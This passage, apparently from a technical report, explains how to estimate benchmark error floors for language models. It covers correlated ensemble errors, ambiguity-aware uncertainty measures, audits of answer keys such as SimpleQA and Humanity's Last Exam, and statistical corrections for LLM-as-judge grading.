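| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding more models of the same sort hardly helps, because together they can never be worth more than 1/δ independent votes, where δ is the correlation between models. With a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. The three frontier models were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

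Forecasting errors are even more highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. Part of any such correlation comes from events nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong at once.

The Tumer-Ghosh formula can also be applied to Kohli's results, in which nine language models had an average error of 32.5% and their majority vote had an error of 28%. With the majority vote used in place of averaged probabilities, the formula gives a floor of 27% if δ is 0 and 24% if δ is 0.39. The true floor must be much lower, because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, and a second panel of 100 would reverse it only on close items. The models shared a bias that the formula can't detect.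 All nine were wrong on 51 items, and about half of their answers on those items were "contradiction", which was the right label for only a sixth of the whole test.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

A more common method uses the models' probabilities without any answer key. It splits the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement among the members

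Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. This is the formula from the first section that Young criticised, with J as the choice of which member to consult. The members' disagreement counts as epistemic on the assumption that they would agree if they were better informed. If that assumption holds, their average entropy would measure how much of the uncertainty belongs to the floor.

The table applies the split to four statements, with invented probabilities of "true" from two models.

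| Statement | Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tomato is a vegetable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An obscure birthday, on which the models guess | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| An obscure birthday, on which both are unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Goldfish forget everything within seconds | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

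The method works for the tomato, and it correctly attributes about half the uncertainty in the second row to ignorance. It fails in the third row, where two models whose probabilities sensibly reflect ignorance of a birthday get the same numbers as two models whose probabilities for the tomato problem are exactly right. In the last row, a shared false belief looks like near certainty, and no formula based on the two probabilities could reveal the mistake.

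### Tests on ambiguous questions

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the third row illustrates a general problem. For any prediction, one possible true distribution of answers would make it perfect and another would make it badly wrong. We therefore can't tell from the prediction alone whether a model is ignorant or the question is ambiguous.

Disagreement among members has a similar problem. Three models asked to name one part of the fire triangle might each be certain of a different answer: heat, fuel and oxygen. Maximum disagreement like this supposedly indicates ignorance, even though all three models are right.

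The same paper explains why these measures had looked so good in earlier tests. Most of those tests used questions with exactly one right answer. If the models spread their probability over several answers to such a question, the right one can't have received much of it, so high entropy guarantees that the models lack knowledge. Low entropy usually means that they are right, as long as they are accurate on average.

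To test the measures on ambiguous questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, a split of 67% to 33%. Measures based on variation in answers, on ensembles and on models' internal states all did little better than chance at finding where a model's distribution was wrong.

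These distributions are a debatable standard, because how often a fact appears in text isn't the probability that an answer key contains it. The floor for that question is also zero if the grader accepts either princess. The theoretical result doesn't depend on the counts, though.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, is an earlier method that needs only one model. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose we ask a model for the most common rock in the Earth's crust, and it answers "granite" six times out of ten and "mafic rock" four times. The entropy is 0.97 bits. Both answers are defensible, since granite dominates the continents and mafic rock dominates the ocean floor. But a model that gives two wrong birthdays in the same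 proportion also gets 0.97 bits, so we can't tell from the entropy alone whether a question has more than one defensible answer or the model doesn't know the answer.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested semantic entropy and five other measures on questions that people had marked as ambiguous or clear, including the one about rocks. The measures predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Semantic entropy was also nearly useless for detecting ambiguity. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, it ranked the ambiguous one higher 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached 73%, but only 60% and 56% on two other datasets. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and larger models may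 do better.

A likely reason is that a model often picks one reading of an ambiguous question and sticks to it, so its answers don't vary. *MAQA* (2024) supports this explanation. It found that the performance of uncertainty measures dropped more on questions that openly ask for several answers than on ambiguous ones, most of which seem to ask for a single answer.

Researchers have tried to fix this in at least two ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, which adds a model's earlier answers to the prompt and repeats the question. If the model has learned that both granite and mafic rock are defensible, adding one of them shouldn't change its answer much, but it may change the answer of a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. In theory this separates lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the question, but it was one of the six measures that predicted errors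 less well on ambiguous questions.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) instead asks a model to list the possible meanings of a question, without answering it. This detected ambiguity better and more efficiently than comparing answers did. However, it also counts some ambiguities that don't add to the error floor because every meaning has the same answer. For example, "the largest planet" could mean the heaviest or the widest, but both are Jupiter.

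### Five AI systems and 1,000 fact-checks

In a comparison posted on a forum in May 2026, five AI systems judged 1,000 claims that people had submitted to a fact-checking platform within the previous 180 days. The systems were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, the same Gemini model with web search, and Sonar Pro, which also searches the web. Each had to label every claim "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false", without explaining its choice.

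| Verdicts | Claims | Fewest possible wrong verdicts per claim |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 328 | 0 |
| Four agree | 224 | 1 |
| Three agree | 316 | 2 |
| No majority | 132 | 3 |

On 211 claims, at least one system answered "true" and another "false". If every claim has exactly one correct label, at least 1,252 of the 5,000 verdicts (25%) were wrong.

Treating the five systems as annotators gives the same number as the plug-in estimate of the floor, because both calculations count the votes against the most popular answer. But that number is a poor estimate of the floor. Some of the disagreement comes from vague labels. The five systems never all chose "mostly true" for the same claim, and they all chose "misleading" only four times. Some comes from unequal information, since only two systems could look up recent news. The two versions of Gemini, which differed mainly in web search,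 gave different labels to a quarter of the claims. The method also treats obscure claims as ambiguous even when a good source would settle them, and it treats a claim as settled if all five systems share a false belief about it.

The post has no human labels, so it can't show which system was right about any claim. The claims also cluster around news events, each system answered only once, and the systems with search could have found the platform's own verdicts online. The post is decent evidence that frontier models often disagreed about fresh claims in early 2026, but it doesn't show how many of those claims were ambiguous.

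### When models can replace human annotators

Models are better at giving the most likely label than at showing how people's opinions would split. In *SynthAVE*, the 21 judges were worth only 2.6 votes, but the panel still labelled products more accurately than any single judge. But on Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In Kohli's tests, the panel barely beat its best member on one dataset and lost to it on the others.

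Estimating the floor also requires knowing how opinion splits on each item. Kohli found that the panel's entropy on an item correlated at only 0.30 with that of the 100 annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Panels of people were worth roughly twice as many independent votes as the panel of models.

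We can estimate how much human labelling such a panel would save. Suppose an evaluator measures human disagreement on 200 items, runs the panel on thousands, and uses the 200 to correct the panel's average. If human and panel disagreement have a correlation of r, this reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction r², compared with using the 200 human-labelled items alone. With r = 0.30, the reduction is 9%, equivalent to having humans label about 20 more items. With r = 0.9, it would be equivalent to more than 800.

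A panel can therefore replace annotators if, on a human-labelled sample of the same kind of item, it reproduces the correct labels or the split of opinion, whichever the evaluator needs. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting method. A sample that small can reveal a bad panel but can't confirm that a panel is very accurate, because even with no mistakes in 100 items, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

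A more diverse panel is worth trying, but the sample should be used to check whether it helps. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the panel's effective number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and its accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

The panel should also be more accurate than the models it tests. Kim and colleagues replaced the answer key with one strong model's answers and found that weaker models scored too high, because the key now contained mistakes those models shared. Models more accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too low, because they lost a point wherever they were right and the key was wrong.

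A panel that isn't good enough to replace annotators can still help decide which items they should label first. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63% of the rest, so it makes sense to start with the split items and a random sample of the unanimous ones, to catch mistakes that all the models share.

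## Auditing the reference answers

A panel of models can suggest which questions to recheck, but someone still has to check whether the reference answers are true. The estimators in the previous sections start from the labels, so they can't detect a consistent mistake in them.

An audit compares the answer key with outside sources. A good design has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions.
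2. Have a qualified person look up the answer to each one without seeing the reference answer.
3. Compare the new answers with the key.
4. Wherever they differ, have someone else go through the sources and decide which answer is right.
5. Sort the questions into sound, wrong and ambiguous.

An auditor can correct a wrong reference answer but has to reword or drop an ambiguous question.

If 3% of the questions are faulty, a sample of 200 will contain about six of them, and the 95% interval will run from 1.4% to 6.4%. A sample of 1,000 narrows it to between 2.1% and 4.3%.

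Without random sampling, an audit can find many errors and still not give an error rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a test on long documents by checking questions where one AI system confidently gave an answer that differed from the key. This finds faults efficiently, but the paper acknowledges that the error rate of the whole test remains unmeasured. It also left unchanged about 95 questions where a capable system disagreed with the key, because the auditors couldn't prove the key wrong.

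### Answering afresh or checking the key

Many audits skip the second step and ask people to approve or reject an answer they can see. This is much cheaper. Ding, Botzer and Weninger paid crowd workers about four cents per label to do it in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021). The risk is that people tend to accept the option in front of them, which is called the default effect.

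The labels in that experiment linked names in a text to Wikipedia pages. Workers opened each linked page and could accept, change or remove the link. Some links came from the answer keys of eight standard datasets and the rest from two models. The models did poorly when scored against the keys, but the workers accepted nearly all the links and often accepted the models' links at a higher rate than the keys'.

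The default effect probably inflated all of these rates, especially as only one worker checked each set of links. But the workers received links from the keys and the models at random, so the effect should have inflated the rates for both about equally. The comparison between the keys and the models is therefore more reliable than the rates. An auditor who can't collect fresh answers could likewise show each checker the reference answer and a model's answer in random order, without saying which is which.

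Expert reviewers can also miss many errors. Epoch AI, a research group, had a random subsample of FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics problems, reviewed a second time and found errors in about 5% of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The reviews may have defined errors differently, but an eightfold difference suggests that the earlier reviewers approved many faulty problems.

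### SimpleQA's estimate of 3%

SimpleQA, the OpenAI test from which SimpleQA Verified was made, provides a good example of a blind audit. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes how paid trainers searched the web and wrote short questions with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the 4,326 questions on which the two agreed.

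A third trainer then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and disagreed with the key on 56. OpenAI inspected those 56 by hand and found that half came from mistakes by the third trainer or the grader. The other 28 had real faults, such as an ambiguous question or websites that contradict each other. OpenAI therefore estimated the test's inherent error rate at about 3%, half of what it would have been if every disagreement had counted as a fault.

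With 28 faults in 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the fault rate is about 1.9% to 4.0%, or 84 to 174 faulty questions in the full test.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the true error rate is probably higher than the estimate. Nobody inspected the 944 matches, some of which could be false answers that all three trainers took from the same website. The earlier filter makes this more likely because it removed mistakes that only one of the first two trainers made and kept those they shared. If the third trainer repeated a third of the answer key's errors, the true rate would be about 4.2%.

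### Faults collect among the questions a model misses

As the first section explained, a test's own faults account for more of the measured error as scores rise. To work out how much more, let f be the share of faulty questions and e the share of sound questions that the model misses. If the model also misses every faulty question, then

faulty share of the misses = f / (f + (1 − f) × e)

For a test with 3% faulty questions, this gives

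| Sound questions missed | Measured error | Faulty share of the misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 6% |
| 25% | 27.3% | 11% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 24% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 61% |

Inspecting what a strong model gets wrong is therefore the quickest way to find faults, but it overlooks the questions on which the model matched a false reference answer. Dropping only the faulty questions that one model missed is also unfair to other models, because it can raise that model's score but never lower it.

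A better plan is to inspect all the misses and a random sample of the hits. On a 1,000-question test, a model with a measured error of 12.7% has 127 misses and 873 hits. If an auditor checks 100 of the hits and finds nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the hits, or 26 questions, could still be faulty. That is nearly as many as the 30 faults among the misses, so the total number of faults remains quite uncertain even after a clean sample.

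Selecting questions for difficulty also increases the share that are faulty. If a developer kept only the questions missed by the model with 12.7% error, that share would rise from 3% to 24%. SimpleQA used a milder form of this selection, since most of its questions had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly.

### What SimpleQA Verified removed

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates, such as some of the 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded, and checked the remaining answers against sources. They reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at every step, using the harmonic mean described in the first section.

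| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove similar questions, by embedding | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove similar questions, by shared words | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Source check, answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
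| Source check, numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The source check used the original reference pages and several models with web search. It first removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, then 44 whose sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the reference answer. In total, it removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%.

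This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 3%, because the 1,218 questions had been selected for difficulty. When choosing between questions that shared a source, removing similar questions and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Each of these steps made a faulty question more likely than a sound one to stay in.

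But selection can't explain the whole difference. OpenAI estimates that the full test has at most about 174 faulty questions. The step based on publishers' crawler rules removed 30% of the questions regardless of difficulty, so it should have removed about 30% of the faulty ones too. Even if every other step had kept all the remaining faulty questions, only about 120 would have reached the source check, which removed 145 questions.

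The source check must therefore have found faults that the third trainer missed, applied a stricter standard, or both. If two websites disagree but all three trainers used the same one, OpenAI's audit would count the question as sound, while the source check might remove it. The 12% includes such cases, so it isn't a rate of false answers.

The source check raised Gemini's score by 2.5 points. Accepting a range of numbers added another 1.9 points without removing any questions. For example, the reference longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and a grader now accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Dropping the easiest questions then lowered the score by 2.8 points, leaving it within a point of where it started, so comparing only the first and last scores hides most of the effect of the cleaning.

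Gemini's scores also suggest that models don't miss every faulty question. If we treat the score as the share of correct answers, Gemini matched the key on about 658 questions before the source check and 606 after it, so it matched the key on about 52 of the 145 removed questions, or just over a third. If a model in the earlier example matches the key on a third of the faulty questions, faults make up 17% of its misses instead of 24%.

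### Audits of fact-checking datasets

Fact-checking datasets often contain labels for whether a document supports a statement, and audits have found more faults in them than OpenAI found in SimpleQA. In the audit of 14 such datasets described in the first section, Seo and colleagues judged 6.7% of the 1,749 items mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. They put the ambiguous items in a dataset called GRAYFACTS and the rest, with corrected labels, in one called CLEARFACTS.

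Two people read a model's reasoning on each of the 344 items checked by hand and decided whether it was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. They counted the label as wrong only if both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable about the item. Their first judgements matched on only 52% of the items, and they rechecked 171 to rule out simple mistakes. Because they were checking an argument instead of answering the questions themselves, the default effect would have favoured the model.

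In 38% of the ambiguous items, the document gave incomplete information, such as a surname when the statement used a full name. Another 30% had wording with more than one meaning. In 20%, the answer depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean the football club Manchester United. Most of the rest involved rounding, such as whether 1000.3 in the document supports 1000 in the statement.

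Every model scored higher on the cleaned data, but MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, gained the least. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, while OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. As a result, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, and o1 moved up from third to second.

Part of that fall may come from the design of the audit. People inspected an item only if one of four large language models had disagreed with its label. Other large models probably disagreed with many of the same labels, so removing or correcting them was bound to help those models more than a small one with different training. On GRAYFACTS, scored with the original labels, MiniCheck got 30.9 and o1 got 9.4. Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of the ranking, but this only reduces the problem, because large models make many of the same errors. Inspecting a random sample of the 1,405 uninspected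 items would help show how much of the new ranking is real.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took more care to avoid biasing the checkers. They studied four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark for testing whether one text is consistent with another. A panel of four language models, each with four different prompts, labelled 160 items from each dataset. Wherever the panel disagreed with the original label, two experts independently judged the item without seeing either label, then discussed any differences.

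| Dataset | Panel disagreed | Original label wrong | Lower limit for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

One item in BEGIN contains a text calling Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The original label wrongly marks the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with that text.

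When the panel and the labels disagreed, the panel was still wrong slightly more often. The experts sided with the panel in 46% of these cases, which works out to 84 of 182. When the panel was more than 95% confident, the experts sided with it more than two-thirds of the time, so its confidence is useful for deciding which labels to check first.

These error rates are also minimums, because the experts didn't review items where the panel agreed with the original label. But the experts had to settle on one answer for each item, so some of the 84 items counted as label errors may be ambiguous.

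### Flagging suspect labels automatically

Confident learning, an older method, finds suspect labels with only one classifier. The classifier learns from part of the data and predicts labels for the rest, so an item's own label can't influence its prediction. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten well-known image, text and audio datasets.

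The method then works out how confident the classifier usually is about each class. Suppose items labelled "false" get an average probability of 0.7 for "false". If an item labelled "true" gets 0.7 or more for "false", the method counts it as a probable error. Say this gives an estimate of 50 errors in 1,000 items. For each item, the method subtracts the probability of the most likely other label from the probability of the given label, and it flags the 50 items with the lowest results.

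Crowd workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, so the average error rate of the ten test sets is at least 3.3%. But a flag counted as confirmed whenever fewer than three of five workers supported the given label. In IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative, workers confirmed 725 of 1,310 flags. A majority chose the opposite label in only 173 cases, and there was no majority in the other 552. Clear errors therefore make up 0.7% of the reviews, and most of the reported 2.9% error rate comes from ambiguous reviews.

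Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an item's true class. This assumption fails for factual questions, because annotators are far more likely to mislabel the goldfish myth than a false statement about the boiling point of water. A classifier can also learn the key's systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones. A classifier trained only on a test's other questions also has no basis for judging a stranger's birthday, and the nearest-neighbour bounds fail for the same reason.

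A panel of language models can check the birthday if at least some of them can give the correct date. The panel fails when its models all repeat the same misconception. If the answer key contains it too, the panel misses the error, and if the key is right, the panel flags a correct answer. Web search should reduce both problems but won't help when most websites repeat the misconception.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give the probability that a model of ability θ matches the reference answer as

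c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The probability starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models should match it less often.

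Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if the fit with d = 0 explained the answers better. Suppose weak models match the key on a question 40% of the time and strong ones 5%. They would flag this question, because with d = 0 the curve can fall as ability rises. They would not flag a hard but sound question on which weak models match the key 20% of the time and strong ones 70%.

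They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can pick the better of several responses. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. Simply counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key did almost as well, at 91.5%. In one mislabelled item about business etiquette in Japan, the response labelled as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Many other errors had been copied from older benchmarks.

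GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, with the help of other models' opinions, so the 95% isn't based on human judgement. Any misconception that GPT-5.4 shares with the 114 models would go unnoticed.

The method also misses many faults. Of the 874 items it flagged, 81% (about 708) were wrong or subjective. But 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items (about 550) were faulty too, so it missed around four in ten of the faults that GPT-5.4 could recognise. Before fitting, Land and Bikel had also dropped 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because such items provide no information about ability. Any item whose false reference answer matched the answer every model gave would be among those. Conversely, a correctly labelled but extremely hard question may look mislabelled if even the best models give the same wrong answer.

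Known errors in an answer key can also help detect contamination. On the items flagged as mislabelled, one high-scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which from the model's answers alone.

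### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) was likely to contain many faults because of how it was made. Many outside experts contributed questions, which had to be ones that leading models got wrong. As in the earlier calculation, that condition favours faulty questions. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, also removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search. This made the test harder for models with search, but also made the remaining answers harder for an auditor to confirm.

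In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, audited all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts made the final decision. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

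| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The share of reference answers that are false may be lower than 73%. Some revisions may correct only the worked solution, which accounts for ten of the audit's 19 types of defect. The auditors also classed questions as uncertain if they came from fields where answers are hard to verify, and many of those questions may have correct answers.

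The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many questions had a serious fault. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the test.

Stronger models can gain much more. In the physics audit described in the first section, removing the flawed questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the physics part of this test by 31 points. The physics questions may be worse than average, but we would also expect a large gain if most of a strong model's misses come from faulty questions.

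In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test in its rankings with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and a language model decides whether each answer matches the key. Neither Artificial Analysis' announcement nor its methodology explains how the makers chose the questions or checked the answers. Zhai and colleagues found only 668 questions sound as released, so at least 332 of the 1,000 must have been revised or come from the groups that they revised or left uncertain.

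Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50%, respectively, on the knowledge questions. The lower knowledge scores could reflect gaps in the models' knowledge, errors in the answer key, or both. If 5% of the knowledge questions were faulty, those questions would account for at most five of the 42 points that Opus 5.5 loses. If a quarter were faulty, as the score gains suggest for the original test, they could account for more than half of the lost points.

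## Dividing a measured error rate among its causes

Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions of a benchmark and the grader passes 900 of the answers. The measured error rate is 10%, but the calculation below estimates that the model failed on about 44 questions, or 4.4%. The calculation has three steps: correcting for the grader's mistakes, auditing the answers that really don't match the key, and finding wrong answers that passed because the key contains the same mistake.

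### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An answer is a match if it agrees with the reference answer, even if the reference answer is false. The grader's sensitivity is the share of matches it passes, and its specificity is the share of mismatches it rejects. People measure both by regrading a sample of answers by hand. Suppose they find a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90.

Let θ be the share of answers that match. The grader passes 97% of these and, by mistake, 10% of the rest:

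0.90 = 0.97 × θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives, in general,

θ = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here θ is 0.80 / 0.87, or about 0.92, so about 920 answers match the key and 80 don't. As a check, the grader should pass 892 of the 920 matches and 8 of the 80 mismatches, for a total of 900.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. They show that the raw score is too high when θ is below

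(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when θ is above it. For this grader the turning point is 77%. A model that matches the key 60% of the time would score 62%, and one that matches it every time would score only 97%, so the raw scores make models look more alike than they are.

### From mismatches to model failures

People who read the 100 rejected answers will find about 72 real mismatches and 28 matches that the grader should have passed. The other eight mismatches are among the 900 passes. We assume that these eight resemble the 72, and that an audit of the kind described in "Auditing the reference answers" divides the 80 into 30 key errors, 15 ambiguous questions and 35 model failures.

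Some of the 920 matches may also be wrong answers that agree with a wrong key. Suppose people check 200 matches against outside sources and find two such cases. At that 1% rate, about nine of the 920 matches should be wrong, which brings the model failures to 35 + 9 = 44.

The table shows where all 1,000 answers end up, rounded so that the rows and columns add up.

| The model's answer | Passed | Rejected | Total |
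|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and matches the key | 883 | 28 | 911 |
| Wrong, but matches a false reference answer | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Right, but the reference answer is false | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Defensible answer to an ambiguous question | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Wrong, and doesn't match the key | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Fewer than a third of the rejections are the model's fault, while 12 of its failures earned a point.

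If its answers to the ambiguous questions stayed the same, a model that made none of the 44 mistakes would score about 92.3%, which is 2.3 percentage points higher than this model. It would gain credit on about 30 questions that this model got wrong, but lose credit on about eight where it no longer repeated the key's mistake. The error floor for a truthful model is therefore about 7.7% with this key and this grader.

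### How uncertain the result is

Each step adds its own uncertainty. For the grader correction, Lee and colleagues give the variance of θ as

[ P(1 − P)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where P is the share passed, n is the number of answers the grader marked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of matches and mismatches that people regraded. Suppose they regraded 200 matches and 100 mismatches. The 95% interval for θ is then 92.0% plus or minus 3.3 points, which means anywhere from 47 to 114 mismatches.

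The sensitivity contributes most, because most of the answers are matches. If it were really 0.95, there would be 59 mismatches, and if it were 0.99, there would be 101. Lee and colleagues also work out the best way to split the regrading between matches and mismatches. Their rule would put about five in six of the 300 hand grades on matches, but here that would only narrow the margin from 3.3 points to 3.2.

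The next table shows the resulting uncertainty in the number of model failures. Its calculations treat the 1,000 questions as a sample of all the questions the benchmark could have included.

| Step | Estimate | 95% interval | Effect on the 44 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader correction | 80 mismatches | 47 to 114 | −15 to +15 |
| Audit of the mismatches | 44% are model failures | 32% to 55% | −9 to +9 |
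| Check of the matches | 1% share the key's mistake | 0.1% to 3.6% | −8 to +24 |
| All three together | 44 failures | about 25 to 73 | −19 to +29 |

Even the top of that range is well below 100. The range also doesn't account for mistakes by the auditors, who may call a clear question ambiguous.

An evaluator who has read all 100 rejections can improve on the Rogan-Gladen correction, because they have counted the grader's wrong rejections and don't need to estimate its sensitivity. Here, 32 of the rejected answers were real failures, so only the number of failures among the 900 passes remains uncertain. If a random sample of 200 passes contains three failures, the total number of failures is between about 36 and 68. If a sample of 600 contains eight, the total is between about 40 and 50. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when there are too many models or questions for people to read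 every rejection.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two items in each of 65,704 pairs, drawn from different reviewers, were similar. On 164 pairs that people had also judged, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. To get an interval, the study resampled the reviewed papers 10,000 times, each time also redrawing the sensitivity and specificity from the range of values consistent with such small samples.

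### Where the correction fails

The variance grows quickly as the grader gets worse, because the formula divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². A sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90 multiply the variance by 1.3. If both were 0.65, they would multiply it by 11. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the error rate can't be corrected, because the grader passes mismatches as often as matches.

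The formula can't correct for a grader that flags nothing, either. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model looked for defects in conversations with automated agents and flagged none in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flagged share of zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines a further risk in comparing models. Evaluators often measure a grader's accuracy once and use the result for every model. Suppose model A matches the key 92% of the time and model B 93%, but B writes longer answers, so the grader's sensitivity is 0.97 for A and 0.94 for B. If the evaluator uses 0.97 for both, the corrected scores are 92% for A and 90% for B, which wrongly ranks A above B.

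### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines a few human grades with many automatic ones, but doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. The grader marks everything, people regrade a random sample, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the two:

estimate = share the grader passes + (share people pass in the sample − share the grader passes in the sample)

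Suppose people regrade 200 further answers from the same model to questions of the same kind. They pass 184 and the grader passes 180, a difference of two percentage points. Adding that difference to the grader's 90% on the main test gives 92%, the same as before.

The margin of error is 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the 200 human grades alone. With an unlimited supply of automatically graded answers, it would fall to 2.6 points, which would otherwise take about 420 human grades. Fewer human grades are needed because they are used only to estimate the difference between the automatic grader's grades and human ones. The grader is usually right, so this difference varies less from answer to answer than correctness does.

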